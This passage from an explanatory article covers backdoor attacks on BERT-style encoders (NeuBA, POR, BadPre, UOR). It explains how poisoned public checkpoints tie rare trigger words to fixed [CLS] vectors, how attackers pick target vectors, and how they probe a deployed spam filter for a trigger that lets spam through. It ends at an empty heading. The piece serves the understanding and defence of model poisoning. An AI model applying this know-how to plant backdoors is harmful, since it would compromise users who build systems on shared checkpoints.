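# Backdoors that tie trigger words to a fixed [CLS] vector in BERT-style encoders

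## BERT-style encoders, classification heads and poisoned checkpoints

A text encoder is a neural network that turns text into vectors, which are lists of numbers. BERT, which Google researchers published in 2018, is the best-known example, and RoBERTa is a later variant. Most people download a checkpoint (a file of trained weights) rather than train an encoder from scratch. They then attach a small classifier and train the combination on their own task, such as filtering spam or sorting reviews into positive and negative.

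In 2021 two research groups described a way to exploit this habit. An attacker trains an encoder to produce the same preset vector, at the position most text classifiers use, for every text containing a chosen trigger word. The attacker then publishes the checkpoint. Someone who builds a spam filter on it can end up with a filter that gives every text containing the trigger the same label, even though the attacker didn't know anyone would use the checkpoint for spam filtering.

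### From a sentence to a label

Suppose a classifier that sorts reviews into positive and negative receives the sentence "the film was dull". BERT's tokenizer first splits the text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary of about 30,000. It keeps common words whole and breaks rare ones into pieces, so "pulchritude" becomes four tokens. It then adds a special token, [CLS] (short for "classification"), before the text and a separator token after it, so the four-word example becomes six tokens.

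Each token starts out as a vector of 768 numbers, the sum of three learned vectors: one for the token itself, one for its position, and one that marks which passage it belongs to when the input is a pair. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) describes two main model sizes. In the smaller, BERT-base, the six vectors pass through twelve layers. Within each layer, a mechanism called self-attention mixes a weighted share of the other tokens' vectors, from both left and right, into each token's vector. A small network then transforms each vector separately. After the twelfth layer there are still six vectors of 768 numbers, but each now depends on the whole sentence.

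The [CLS] vector is the encoder's output at the first position. The [CLS] token is the same in every text, so any difference between two texts' [CLS] vectors must come from the other tokens through attention. This makes the vector a convenient summary of the text, and a classifier normally uses it and ignores the outputs at the other positions.

Two small steps remain. Write h for the [CLS] vector:

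p = tanh(A·h + a)

z = W·p + b

The first line is the pooler. It multiplies h by a 768-by-768 matrix A, adds a constant vector a, and applies the tanh function, which maps each of the 768 results to a value between −1 and 1. The second line is the classification head. Its matrix W has one row of 768 weights for each label, so a two-label head has 1,536 weights plus two constants in b. The result z holds one score per label. If the scores for the dull film are 2.1 for "negative" and −1.7 for "positive", the usual conversion to probabilities (softmax) gives about 98% and 2%, and the classifier outputs "negative". Devlin and colleagues write the head as if it acted directly on the [CLS] vector. The *BERT* documentation page from Hugging Face, the company that runs the largest public hub for such models, puts the pooler between the vector and the head.

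The classification head sees the text only through the [CLS] vector, so two texts with the same [CLS] vector get the same scores and label, however different their wording.

### Pretraining and fine-tuning

The encoder's weights come from pretraining on unlabelled text, mostly through masked-language modelling, a fill-in-the-blank task. The training program picks 15% of the tokens at random to predict. In an example from Devlin and colleagues, it picks "hairy" in the sentence "my dog is hairy". It replaces the word with a mask symbol 80% of the time and with a random word, such as "apple", 10% of the time, and leaves it unchanged the remaining 10%. The model uses the encoder's output at that position to assign a probability to every token in the vocabulary, and training adjusts the weights to make "hairy" more probable.

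BERT's second pretraining task is next-sentence prediction. The model receives two passages and predicts whether the second followed the first in the source, as it does in half of the pairs. It makes this prediction from the [CLS] vector, passed through the pooler. This is the only pretraining task that scores the [CLS] position directly. Devlin and colleagues warn that the vector is not a meaningful summary of a sentence until the model is fine-tuned.

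People download encoders from strangers because pretraining takes far more compute than fine-tuning. Pretraining BERT-base took four days on 16 of Google's TPU chips, running for a million steps on 3.3 billion words of books and Wikipedia. To fine-tune the encoder, the user adds a classification head with random initial weights and trains on labelled examples, updating every weight in both the head and the encoder. Devlin and colleagues recommend two to four passes through the data at a low learning rate, and say that an hour on a single Cloud TPU is enough to replicate any result in their paper.

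Fine-tuning also creates two difficulties for an attacker. First, the head does not exist when the attacker publishes the encoder, and its final weights will depend on the user's data and the random initialization. Second, fine-tuning updates the encoder too, so it may overwrite whatever the attacker put there. *Red Alarm for Pre-trained Models* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2021), which introduced the neuron-level backdoor attack (NeuBA), addresses the second difficulty. It assumes that fine-tuning changes a pretrained model only a little, so a response tied to a word that rarely occurs in the user's data should survive.

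### What a backdoor is, and what the attacker knows

A backdoor is a hidden response that someone has trained into a model. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, gave an early account of the idea for image classifiers. One of their examples is a road-sign classifier that works properly until a particular sticker appears on a stop sign, at which point it reports a speed limit. A successful backdoor has to meet two requirements:

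- On clean inputs the model behaves normally, or the user will reject it at the first accuracy check.
- On inputs with the trigger the attacker controls the output. The attack is targeted if it produces a label the attacker wants, and untargeted if any wrong label will do.

Gu and colleagues already considered a user who downloads a model and retrains it. They took a backdoored classifier for American road signs and retrained it on Swedish ones, and its accuracy was on average 25% worse when the trigger was present. This effect was untargeted, and the model's original trigger was tied to American labels.

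An encoder has no class labels when the attacker releases it, so both requirements apply to its [CLS] vector instead. The vector should be close to a clean encoder's vector on clean text and equal to a preset target vector on triggered text. An extra term in the training loss, called the poisoning loss, pulls the vectors of triggered texts towards that target.

Shen, Ji and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Pre-trained Models Can Transfer to All*, describe the scenario in most detail. Their method, POR, is named after the "predefined output representation" that serves as its target vector. The attacker uploads a poisoned encoder to a public hub, perhaps presenting it as a specialist model for biomedical text or as the newest architecture. Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020), in *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, suggest the attacker could also present it as a mirror copy of a standard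 set of weights. A company downloads the encoder, fine-tunes it on spam data and uses the resulting filter in an email service. The attacker knows nothing about the task, the labelled data, the training settings or the head.

Poisoned checkpoints could affect many people. Hugging Face (2026) reported in *State of Open Source on Hugging Face* that its hub had 13 million users and more than 2 million public models in 2025. BERT is an old model for the field, but it is still widely used. Cloudsmith's *top 10 most popular llm models on hugging face* lists 40.1 million downloads in a month for the standard lower-case version of BERT-base.

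Fixing the [CLS] vector does not fix the label that the classifier assigns to it. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned the same poisoned BERT with different random seeds and found that the same trigger led to different labels. The attacker therefore has to test triggers after the spam filter is deployed. In the scenario of Shen and colleagues, the attacker sends the classifier text containing a trigger and checks the label. The attacker tries different triggers until one produces "not spam", and can then use that trigger to get spam past the filter. This is why both methods plant several triggers in one encoder, each with its own target vector, in the hope that every label will have at least one trigger that leads to it.

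*Patronus*, a defence paper by Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2025), assumes that the attacker has no access to the environment in which the victim runs the model. Such an attacker could still plant triggers but would have to guess their effect. I don't expect this assumption to hold for a spam filter, because anyone can open an account and mail a test message to it. It is more realistic for a classifier that a company uses internally and whose results outsiders never see.

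### Three measures

**Attack success rate (ASR)** is the share of texts from other classes that the classifier assigns to the target class when they contain the trigger. If 200 negative reviews contain the trigger and the classifier labels 186 of them positive, the ASR is 93%. A clean classifier also makes mistakes, so the baseline is above zero. Kurita and colleagues, who call essentially the same quantity the label flip rate, measured 4.2% for a clean BERT on movie-review sentences.

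**Clean accuracy** is the percentage of trigger-free texts that the fine-tuned classifier labels correctly. The useful baseline is a clean encoder after the same fine-tuning. A backdoor that lowers accuracy by several points risks being detected. For unbalanced data, such as in toxic-comment detection, several papers instead report an F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms.

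**Insertion count (E)** is the smallest number of trigger insertions that changes a text's predicted label to the one the trigger leads to. If a review stays negative with one copy of the trigger and turns positive with two, its E is 2. Papers report the average over many texts, and a lower average means a stronger attack.

Shen and colleagues introduced E because they distrusted ASR for text. An image trigger is usually a single patch in a fixed place, but a trigger word can be inserted into a text any number of times, and one copy among several hundred words may have no effect. The same poisoned encoder might therefore have an ASR near 0% on long emails with one insertion each, while many insertions could raise it to 100% on short texts. Kurita and colleagues inserted one trigger word into movie-review sentences averaging 11 words, three into social-media posts averaging 32, and thirty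 across chains of several emails averaging 328 words per chain. Using roughly one trigger for every eleven words is a sensible way to keep the density constant, but a reader who sees only the success rates would not guess that each email chain contained thirty trigger words.

If extra copies of a trigger never undo a flip, the ASR at a given number of insertions is the share of texts whose E is no higher than that number. An ASR is therefore incomplete without the number of insertions. For example, if half of the texts have an E of 1 and the other half an E of 3, the average E is 2, and the ASR is 50% with one insertion and 100% with three.

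Longer texts tend to need more insertions, so E is not directly comparable between datasets either. To account for length, Shen and colleagues also report the share of a text's characters that the inserted triggers make up. Their definition of E also assigns no value to a text that never flips, so the average depends on how experimenters treat such texts.

### From labels to vectors

The earlier attacks tied triggers to labels. Gu and colleagues did so for images in 2017, and in April 2020 Kurita and colleagues applied the idea to pretrained BERT weights with RIPPLES, an attack that needs the victim's task data or data from a similar task. Shen and colleagues describe an earlier attack on image models, the "latent backdoor", which ties a trigger to the internal representation of a chosen class but works only if the victim's task includes that class. NeuBA, in January 2021, and Shen and colleagues'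 own POR, that November, dropped labels altogether and tied triggers to arbitrary vectors. Both papers claim to be first in some respect, although the POR paper also benchmarks its method against NeuBA. In May 2023, *UOR*, by Du, Li and colleagues, replaced the hand-picked vectors and trigger words with ones that an optimisation procedure selects. Much of the newer research on backdoors concerns models that write text. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026), for example, cites attacks in which a trigger makes a model answer harmful requests or produce exploitable code.

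## How training ties a trigger to a fixed [CLS] vector

An attacker who wants to tie a trigger to a vector starts with an encoder that already works and trains it further on two kinds of text: clean text, and text with the trigger inserted. The poisoning loss applies to the triggered text, and a second loss keeps the encoder's behaviour on clean text normal. Wei, Meng and colleagues (2023), in *LMSanitator*, a paper about detecting these backdoors, put the attacks into one formula, which the attacker minimises by adjusting the encoder's weights θ:

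λₑ · E[Lₑ(f(x*; θ), v)] + λᵤ · E[Lᵤ(f(x; θ))]

Here f(x; θ) is the encoder's output for a clean text x, x* is a text that contains the trigger, v is the target vector for that trigger, and E is the average over the training texts. Lₑ is the poisoning loss, and Lᵤ is a "utility" loss that preserves the encoder's behaviour on clean texts. The constants λₑ and λᵤ weight the two losses. The training texts need no labels because the attacker chooses v.

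NeuBA and POR both use mean squared error (MSE) as the poisoning loss, which is the average squared difference between the 768 entries of the output [CLS] vector and those of the target vector. The two methods differ in the utility loss.

### NeuBA: pretraining plus a poisoning loss

NeuBA uses the encoder's own pretraining task as the utility loss. Leaving out the balancing constants, the objective for several triggers is:

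L(θ) = L_MLM(x; θ) + Σₜ MSE(h(x ⊕ t; θ), vₜ)

L_MLM is the masked-language-modelling loss, which is high when the model gives a low probability to the hidden words. In the other term, x ⊕ t is text x with trigger t inserted, h is the output vector that the attack controls, and vₜ is the target vector for trigger t. The sum runs over all the triggers, so one training run plants all of them.

The attacker trains the BERT version on BookCorpus, a large collection of novels that was also part of BERT's original training data, for 40,000 steps, 4% as many as BERT's own pretraining. The attacker doesn't need to pretrain a model from scratch, and Zhang and colleagues call the procedure "additional training" in the 2023 journal version of their paper. The six triggers are mathematical symbols that rarely occur in ordinary text: ≈, ≡, ∈, ⊆, ⊕ and ⊗.

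The masked-language-modelling loss preserves the encoder's language features, which a user's fine-tuning relies on. If the attacker trained on the poisoning loss alone, training would optimise only the output for triggered texts, and those features could degrade.

This protection is incomplete because the final [CLS] output plays no part in predicting the hidden words. If masked-language modelling is the whole utility loss, as Wei and colleagues describe it, nothing directly penalises a change in the [CLS] vector of clean text. With a single trigger, an encoder that produced the target vector for every text, triggered or clean, would have a perfect poisoning loss and could predict hidden words as well as before. It would also be useless for classification, since the head would receive the same vector for every text.

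Planting six triggers with different target vectors makes this outcome less likely, because the encoder has to tell the triggers apart and can't output the same vector for every input. The [CLS] vector for clean text can still change during training, but this may do little harm in practice as long as the vector keeps varying with the text. RoBERTa's pretraining omits next-sentence prediction, so no pretraining task scores its [CLS] vector, yet the model fine-tunes very well.

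### POR: imitation of a frozen copy

POR closes the gap by dropping masked-language modelling, so the training texts contain no blanks for the encoder to fill in. Shen and colleagues download a pretrained BERT and duplicate it. They freeze one copy and train the other to reproduce nearly all of the frozen copy's outputs.

Suppose a text has N tokens between [CLS] and the closing separator. The trained encoder then produces N + 2 vectors, T₀ to T_N+1, where T₀ belongs to [CLS]. Write T′ᵢ for the frozen copy's vector at the same position. On clean text the loss is:

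L_clean = Σ MSE(Tᵢ, T′ᵢ), for i = 0 to N + 1

On triggered text, with V as the target vector, it is:

L_triggered = MSE(T₀, V) + Σ MSE(Tᵢ, T′ᵢ), for i = 1 to N + 1

The only difference is at the [CLS] position, where V replaces the frozen copy's answer.

Shen and colleagues say that without the clean-text loss, the [CLS] vector of clean text would also turn into the target vector. This is the collapse that NeuBA's objective doesn't directly rule out, and a small example shows how POR prevents it. Shrink the vectors to two entries. Let the frozen copy's [CLS] vector for some sentence be (−0.3, 0.5), whether or not the trigger is present, and let the target be (1, 1). Only the [CLS] errors matter here:

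- An encoder that always outputs (1, 1) has no error on the triggered sentence and an error of 0.97 on the clean one.
- An encoder that ignores the trigger and always outputs (−0.3, 0.5) has the same two errors the other way round.
- An encoder that splits the difference and always outputs (0.35, 0.75) has an error of about 0.24 on each, or 0.49 in total.

No constant output can bring the total below 0.49. To reach zero, the encoder has to give different outputs for the two versions of the sentence, which differ only in the trigger. So the two [CLS] terms together force the encoder to detect the trigger.

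On clean text, the loss terms for the other positions preserve the encoder's output vectors outside [CLS], which some users need. A named-entity recogniser, for example, reads all the output vectors to label each word as part of a name or not, and some text classifiers average all the vectors without treating [CLS] specially. On triggered text, the same terms confine the change to [CLS]. Without them, training could reduce the poisoning loss by having the trigger alter the vectors for the whole sentence.

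An attacker who wants to disturb the other positions too can include them in the poisoning loss. For named-entity recognition, Shen and colleagues change the outputs of all tokens when the text contains a trigger and keep them normal otherwise.

Imitating a frozen copy also makes the method easy to move between encoders, because it works for any encoder the attacker can download. Pretraining tasks differ between models, so an attacker who reuses them has to rebuild the right one each time. Shen and colleagues apply the same idea to RoBERTa, ALBERT, DeBERTa, XLNet and BART. The method does require running every training text through two encoders. The attacker discards the frozen copy after training, and the published model has exactly the architecture of a normal BERT.

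### How much poisoned text POR uses

Shen and colleagues take their training text from WikiText-103, a set of Wikipedia articles with about 103 million words. They describe it as BERT's training dataset, which isn't quite right, since BERT's training data was about thirty times larger and included books.

The training set contains 20,000 sampled passages for each of nine triggers, plus 100,000 clean passages, for a total of 280,000. Each trigger passage contains five copies of its trigger, each inserted at a random gap between two words to keep the encoder from relying on the trigger's position. Five copies were probably not the best choice, because a later experiment in the same paper produced stronger backdoors with one or three.

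The strength of the backdoor also depends on the amounts of clean and triggered text. Shen and colleagues varied each from 10,000 to 80,000 samples, repeated the poisoning ten times, and then fine-tuned the encoders on Amazon reviews. The backdoor was strongest with 50,000 to 60,000 triggered samples and 50,000 to 70,000 clean ones. It was weaker when both numbers were small, but also when both were large. They don't explain the second result.

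### Choosing the target vectors

POR's target vectors consist of blocks of +1 and −1. For POR-1, Shen and colleagues divide the 768 entries into eight blocks of 96 and use nine vectors: all −1, then +1 in the first block only, then in the first two blocks, and so on up to all +1. For POR-2, they use three blocks of 256 and all eight combinations of signs, which their conference slides depict as the corners of a cube. Vectors that lie far apart give the attacker a better chance of reaching every label, and POR-2 spreads its vectors more widely. Neighbouring POR-1 vectors differ in only an eighth of their entries, whereas any two POR-2 vectors differ in at least a third. Opposite vectors also help because they tend to produce opposite labels, and Zhang and colleagues give their triggers what they call "contrastive values".

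### Before or after the pooler

The poisoning loss could act on either the raw [CLS] vector h or the pooler's output p.

Shen and colleagues define POR as acting on the raw vector. T₀ is the encoder's output at the first position, the classification head takes T₀ directly, and their description of the method includes no pooler. But the vectors in their printed example of the attack look more like pooler output. The vector for a review sentence containing the trigger "Don Quixote" is 1.00 in every entry shown, while the vector for a similar sentence without the trigger has entries of −0.89, −0.37 and, at the end, 0.88. All of these numbers lie in the range of tanh. This is weak evidence, since raw values often lie between −1 and 1 too, and the row of ones may be the target copied into the table.

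BERT's architecture gives a better reason for doubt. Each layer ends with layer normalisation, which shifts and rescales the 768 entries of a vector so that their mean is zero, then multiplies each entry by a learned scale and adds a learned offset. The scales start at 1 when pretraining begins. Suppose they are all still positive, and suppose one trigger has to produce a raw vector of all +1 and another a raw vector of all −1, as in POR-1. Because the scales and offsets are the same for all texts, every normalised entry would have to be higher for the first trigger than for the second. That is impossible, because the normalised entries have a mean of zero in both cases. An encoder with positive scales therefore cannot produce both vectors, or even get all the signs right for both.

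The pooler has no such restriction and can come very close to either vector. So either POR's poisoning loss acts on the pooler's output, at least in the BERT experiments, or the encoder only roughly matches some of its raw targets. A rough match is possible in principle. When Wei and colleagues poisoned a RoBERTa-base encoder with POR, its output for triggered text had the same pattern of positive and negative signs as the chosen vector but did not equal it.

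There is less evidence on NeuBA. In the abstract of the journal version, Zhang and colleagues write that the attack controls "output representations (the values of output neurons)", which could mean the raw [CLS] vector or the pooler's output.

Whether the attacker fixes the raw [CLS] vector or the pooler's output hardly matters for users of BERT's standard classifier, because a constant raw vector gives a constant pooler output and the head receives a constant either way. It matters more when the pretrained pooler is discarded, as in Hugging Face's standard RoBERTa classifier, which passes the raw vector through a newly initialised layer. If the attacker fixed only the pooler's output, the raw vectors of different triggered texts could still differ, since tanh can map very different inputs to nearly the same output. The new layer's input might then vary more than the attacker intended.

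### Time and hardware

Poisoning an encoder takes little compute because the attacker can start from publicly released pretrained weights instead of pretraining a model from scratch. Wei and colleagues poisoned RoBERTa-base in less than 25 minutes and the larger RoBERTa-large in less than 70, using a single RTX 3090, a graphics card sold for gaming PCs.

These times cover only the poisoning. An attacker would also want to fine-tune the poisoned model on a few tasks to check that the triggers survive and that clean accuracy is normal, and might have to repeat the process several times. Even so, a hobbyist could afford the computing for the whole project.

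### Two variations: BadPre and UOR

*BadPre* (Chen, Meng and colleagues, 2021) attacks pretrained encoders by corrupting the answers in the fill-in-the-blank task, without using a target vector. For example, if "hairy" is hidden in "my dog is hairy" and the sentence also contains the trigger "cf", the training data might give the correct answer as "Tuesday" or some other random word. Random words worked better than antonyms, which the paper also tested. The encoder learns to produce bad representations of text that contains a trigger, and a classifier built on it is then likely to make mistakes. Since training doesn't move the [CLS] vectors of triggered texts toward a single point, there is no reason for those mistakes to share a label. BadPre is therefore an untargeted attack. It can make a spam filter unreliable, but the attacker cannot reliably make the filter answer "not spam".

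UOR keeps the idea of one vector per trigger but lets training find the vectors. Du and colleagues argue that hand-picked vectors may leave parts of the output space uncovered, so that no trigger leads to some of the labels. With n triggers, they sort the training texts into n + 1 groups, one for each trigger and one for clean text. The poisoning loss, a form of contrastive learning, is the average over pairs of texts i and p from the same group of:

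−log [exp(zᵢ · zₚ / τ) / Σₐ exp(zᵢ · zₐ / τ)]

Here zᵢ is the encoder's output for text i, the sum runs over all texts other than i, and τ is a constant that Du and colleagues set to 0.5. The loss is low when a text's vector has large dot products with vectors from its own group and small dot products with all others. Training therefore pulls the vectors for each trigger's texts into a tight cluster and pushes the clusters apart. The centre of each cluster serves as a target vector.

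This loss treats clean texts as one of the groups, so it also pulls their outputs together, which would erase the differences that a classifier needs. A second term counteracts this by using mean squared error, as in POR, to keep these outputs close to those of a clean encoder.

UOR also chooses the trigger words automatically. The search starts from rare words or symbols, such as the six that NeuBA uses, and draws replacements from the 5,000 rarest words in the vocabulary, excluding word fragments. It uses the gradient of the contrastive loss to estimate which replacements would lower that loss most, then tries combinations of the best candidates. Du and colleagues finish the search before they start poisoning the encoder, because if they alternated between the two, each change of trigger would waste the training already done on the old one.

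## Why a fixed vector produces a fixed label

A poisoned encoder outputs nearly the same [CLS] vector, v, for every text that contains a given trigger. Wei and colleagues took 200 film-review sentences, inserted a trigger into each, and plotted the outputs of a POR-poisoned BERT. The points had been scattered without the trigger and gathered in one spot with it. A two-dimensional plot can hide differences in other dimensions, but suppose for now that the vectors are identical. The head then computes the same scores for all of these texts:

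z = W·v + b

Nothing on the right-hand side depends on the text, so z is a fixed list of scores whatever values W and b have after training. Its highest entry always corresponds to the same label. The head doesn't have to be linear, since any fixed function gives the same output for the same input.

The user's training data normally contains no triggers, so the head isn't trained on v. A standard classification head still assigns v a label, because it divides the space of all possible vectors into regions, one for each label, and v lies in one of them even if no ordinary text produces a vector near it. The attacker can therefore choose v without knowing anything about W or b.

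Freezing the encoder tests this reasoning, because the user's training then changes only the head. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2025) did this in *The Ripple Effect* with an encoder poisoned for a different task. They trained BERT to call any film review negative if its first word was "Trump", then replaced the sentiment head with a new one trained to sort encyclopedia entries into 14 categories. On clean entries, the most frequent prediction was "album", at about 17%. When "Trump" replaced the first word, the classifier put 99.88% of the entries under "animal".

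That attack trained towards a label instead of a target vector, so the triggered outputs only had to fall in the region that the new head happened to classify as "animal". A second encoder, trained to classify the same kind of review as positive, distorted the predictions much less. A target vector makes triggered inputs collapse onto one label more reliably.

### A two-label example

With two labels, only the difference between the two scores matters. Let w be the weights for class 1 minus the weights for class 0, and let c be the difference between their biases. The margin is:

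m(v) = w·v + c

The classifier chooses class 1 if the margin is positive and class 0 if it is negative.

Here is an invented example with four entries in place of 768. A user trains a spam filter in which class 1 is "spam" and class 0 is "not spam", and ends up with w = (0.3, −0.1, 0.2, 0.1) and c = 0.1. The attacker has planted one trigger with the target vector v = (1, 1, 1, 1) and another with −v. The margins are:

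m(v) = 0.3 − 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.6

m(−v) = −0.3 + 0.1 − 0.2 − 0.1 + 0.1 = −0.4

The first trigger makes the filter call every message spam, and the second gets every message through. Now keep the weights and raise the bias difference to 0.6:

| Bias difference c | Margin for v | Margin for −v |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.6 (spam) | −0.4 (not spam) |
| 0.6 | 1.1 (spam) | 0.1 (spam) |

With the larger bias, both triggers always produce the same label, and neither helps a spammer. In general, v and −v produce opposite labels exactly when |w·v| > |c|. Here w·v is 0.5, which is greater than the smaller bias of 0.1 but less than the larger bias of 0.6.

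Shen and colleagues use a similar argument to justify planting opposite vectors. Suppose a vector V leads to label 0, with scores G(V) = W·V + B. The attacker wants a second vector V′ with scores −G(V), since negating both scores reverses their order. The attacker can choose V′ but can't change W or B. Shen and colleagues propose V′ = −V, which gives −W·V + B, and describe these as the scores closest to −G(V).

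That is a slight overstatement. The scores for −V differ from −G(V) by 2B, and someone who knew W and B could usually find a vector that gives −G(V) exactly, because the vector has 768 adjustable entries and only two equations to satisfy. But the attacker doesn't know W or B, and −V is a sensible choice for someone who can't tell which label the bias favors.

The argument is weaker with more than two labels. If the biases are small, replacing V with −V reverses the order of the scores, so the classifier predicts the label that scored lowest under V. Neither vector produces the labels in between, so an attacker who wants those needs more vectors pointing in other directions.

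### How far the vector can move

Fine-tuning normally updates the encoder as well as the head. Suppose it changes the output for a triggered text from v to v + d, and let w and c be the head's final values. Then:

m(v + d) = w·v + w·d + c = m(v) + w·d

The label changes only if w·d has the opposite sign to m(v) and is larger in size. Since w·d can't be larger than the length of w times the length of d, a change of label requires:

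‖d‖ > |m(v)| / ‖w‖

In the first version of the spam filter, the length of w is √0.15, or about 0.39. The output for the first trigger would have to move by more than 1.55 to change the label, which is large relative to the vector's length of 2. The output for the second trigger would have to move by more than 1.03, because its margin is smaller. With more than two labels, the same condition applies to the predicted label's margin over each other label, and the nearest boundary sets the limit.

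These are worst-case distances, which assume the vector moves straight toward the boundary. Moving at right angles to w doesn't change the margin, and in 768 dimensions a random direction is nearly at right angles to w. Typically only about 1/28 of a random move's length lies along w, so a random move would have to be much longer to change the label.

Fine-tuning changes the encoder's outputs systematically, though. If the head acts directly on the encoder's output, the training loss pushes the outputs for class 1 texts in the direction of w and those for class 0 texts in the opposite direction. The triggered texts aren't in the training data, but they pass through the same encoder weights, so fine-tuning can shift their outputs somewhat too. If the user's data contains far more examples of one class, this shift may favour that class.

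The label can change even if every entry of the output keeps its sign. If −v shrinks to (−0.1, −0.1, −0.1, −0.1), the margin becomes −0.05 + 0.1 = 0.05, and the filter's label changes to "spam". The vector still points the same way, but it is too short to outweigh the bias.

A change of label isn't necessarily a failure for the attacker. Split d into a part s that is the same for all texts with the trigger and a remainder e that varies from text to text:

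m(v + d) = w·v + (c + w·s) + w·e

The shared part s has the same effect as an extra bias. It may change the trigger's label, but all triggered texts still get the same label, and an attacker can find the new one by testing the triggers after deployment. Only the remainder e can give triggered texts different labels. An attack success rate (ASR) near 100% is therefore good evidence that the triggered outputs still lie in one region, but it doesn't show that they still equal v. Experiments are needed to determine whether fine-tuning leaves the outputs close enough together to get the same label.

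### Which label the trigger leads to

The label a trigger produces depends partly on chance. In the NeuBA paper, Zhang and colleagues tested five random seeds on each of three two-label tasks (review sentiment, toxic language and spam). A seed sets the head's initial weights and usually the order of the training examples. Each trigger's label changed from seed to seed, but its success rate for the new label was usually close to 100%.

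The algebra predicts this because it guarantees a constant label but doesn't determine which one. Both the head and the encoder's output vary with the seed, so the experiment can't show which of them changed the label. The results also weren't uniform. For negative sentiment, the ASR averaged 93% with a standard deviation of almost 14 points, even though Zhang and colleagues counted only the best result for each label under each seed.

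One way to find the label a trigger produces is to give the classifier the trigger alone. Du and colleagues found this unreliable because the output for a lone trigger sometimes falls in a different region from the output for a text that contains it. In the notation above, a lone trigger is a very unusual text with its own remainder e. Du and colleagues instead inserted each trigger into the task's validation texts and took the most common label. A spammer would likewise get a more reliable result by testing the trigger in realistic messages.

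The triggers can also all lead to the same label, as they do in the spam filter with the larger bias. Du and colleagues planted three POR triggers in BERT and fine-tuned it to detect hate speech in forum posts. With both POR-1 and POR-2, the success rate averaged 100% across triggers but 50% across the two labels, because all three triggers led to one label and the attacker could not produce the other. UOR's learned vectors reached both labels on this dataset, but on a set of Twitter posts they all led to one label when UOR used hand-picked trigger words.

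The head's bias probably didn't cause the hate-speech result. BERT's standard code starts the biases at zero and draws the head's weights at random with a standard deviation of 0.02. For a target vector of +1s and −1s, the size of w·v typically starts at about 0.8. Du and colleagues fine-tuned on about 7,000 posts, in batches of 32, with a learning rate of 0.00002. Adam, the usual optimiser, changes each parameter by roughly the learning rate at each step, so even after ten passes through the data, the two biases would be less than 0.1 apart.

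A shared shift in the encoder's output is a more likely explanation. Even with a clean encoder, the classifier leaned heavily towards one label, giving the supposed target label to 76% of the texts from the other class when the same words were inserted. Another possibility is that the poisoned encoder never produced truly opposite vectors.

Zhang and colleagues saw a similar pattern in an image classifier with batch normalisation, which rescales a network's internal values using statistics from many inputs. All of NeuBA's triggers led to the same class in two of three datasets. The researchers suspected that the backdoor was stored in the normalisation parameters and became biased when the user's images differed from the pretraining images. This explanation doesn't apply to BERT, because BERT uses layer normalisation, which treats each input separately.

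Reaching every label is harder when there are more of them. Shen and colleagues poisoned and fine-tuned BERT ten times and counted the share of labels that at least one trigger led to:

| Dataset | Labels | POR-1 (9 triggers) | POR-2 (8 triggers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGNews | 4 | 75% | 95% |
| Subjects | 4 | 77.5% | 90% |
| YouTube | 9 | 45.6% | 67.8% |

Eight triggers can reach at most eight of the nine YouTube labels, or 89%, so the raw percentage understates how well POR-2 did on YouTube. Roughly doubling the number of triggers raised coverage to 82% for POR-2 and 58% for POR-1.

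Zhang and colleagues tested NeuBA only on two-label tasks, but they expected it to perform equally well with many classes because the link between a trigger and its class doesn't depend on the number of classes. By their reasoning, each trigger should still produce a constant label, and this holds, but the label is of limited use if it isn't the one the attacker wants. When Du and colleagues planted six POR-1 triggers and fine-tuned on Yelp reviews with five possible ratings, the triggers succeeded 99.6% of the time on average, but all six led to the same rating.

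### Classifiers that read other outputs

The argument applies to whatever vector the classification head takes as input. Some classifiers give the head the average of all the output vectors. A text of 100 tokens has 102 output vectors, counting the special tokens, so an attack that changes only the [CLS] vector moves this average by 1/102 of that change, which is usually far too little to control the label.

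The attacker can tie the trigger to the encoder's averaged output instead. Shen and colleagues did this with two triggers, "cf" and "tq", then fine-tuned the encoder on Amazon reviews with a head that read the averaged output. The insertion counts were 1.29 and 1.00, so one copy of the trigger was usually enough to change the label. Since an attacker can't know which output a user's classifier will read, Shen and colleagues also poisoned a second BERT for both designs, with "cf" controlling the average and "tq" controlling the [CLS] vector. The counts rose slightly, to 1.41 and 1.68. The test was small, with one dataset and two triggers, but it supports the view that the argument doesn't depend on the [CLS] position.

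Named-entity recognition is a more demanding test because the head labels each token separately. If a trigger gives every position the same vector, every token should get the same label. Shen and colleagues fine-tuned a BERT poisoned in this way on CoNLL 2003, a standard set of news articles. Accuracy on tokens in names fell from 98.47% to 0% with the trigger "cf" and to 0.05% with "tq". The model labeled most of these tokens "not a name".

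The trigger reduced accuracy across all tokens from 99.71% to 73.13%, which is lower than the model would score by labeling every token "not a name". Names can make up at most about 19% of the tokens, given that the clean model scored 99.71% overall and 98.47% on names, so labeling everything "not a name" should be right at least about 81% of the time. Unless the two pairs of figures cover different sets of tokens, the trigger must also have made the model mislabel at least about a tenth of the ordinary words. The outputs were evidently similar enough that the model stopped recognizing names, but not similar enough to give every token the same label.

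Making the model report a particular kind of name is harder than making it miss names. Du and colleagues tried to make the model label the trigger words themselves as names, using six triggers that a clean model treats as ordinary words. Averaged over the labels, the best version of UOR succeeded 33% of the time, compared with 18% for a clean encoder. The triggers produced only three kinds of name label.

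A trigger tied only to [CLS] also cannot control a classifier that reads the output at a mask symbol, so Xu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Universal Vulnerability of Prompt-based Learning Paradigm*, trained a separate link between the trigger and the output at the mask position.

In multiple-choice tasks, a fixed vector doesn't guarantee a fixed answer, even when the head uses [CLS]. The encoder usually runs once for each option, on the question and that option together, and the head turns each [CLS] vector into a single score. The model picks the option with the highest score. A trigger inserted into one option fixes that option's score, but the other options' scores still vary from question to question. A trigger in the shared question gives every option the same score.

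Du and colleagues tested UOR on Swag, a dataset in which the model picks the most plausible of four continuations of a scene. The best version steered the model to a chosen option 34% of the time, compared with 7% for a clean encoder. The model answered incorrectly 66% of the time, compared with 38% for the clean encoder.

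## Measured attack success: original experiments, re-tests and public checkpoints

The algebra implies one label per trigger only while the triggered outputs stay close together, and fine-tuning can scatter them. Four papers report how often a trigger produces the expected label. Their results for POR roughly agree, at least outside spam email, but their results for NeuBA differ widely. On SST-2, a standard set of film-review sentences, the published attack success rate (ASR) for NeuBA on BERT ranges from 12% to more than 90%.

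### NeuBA's own results

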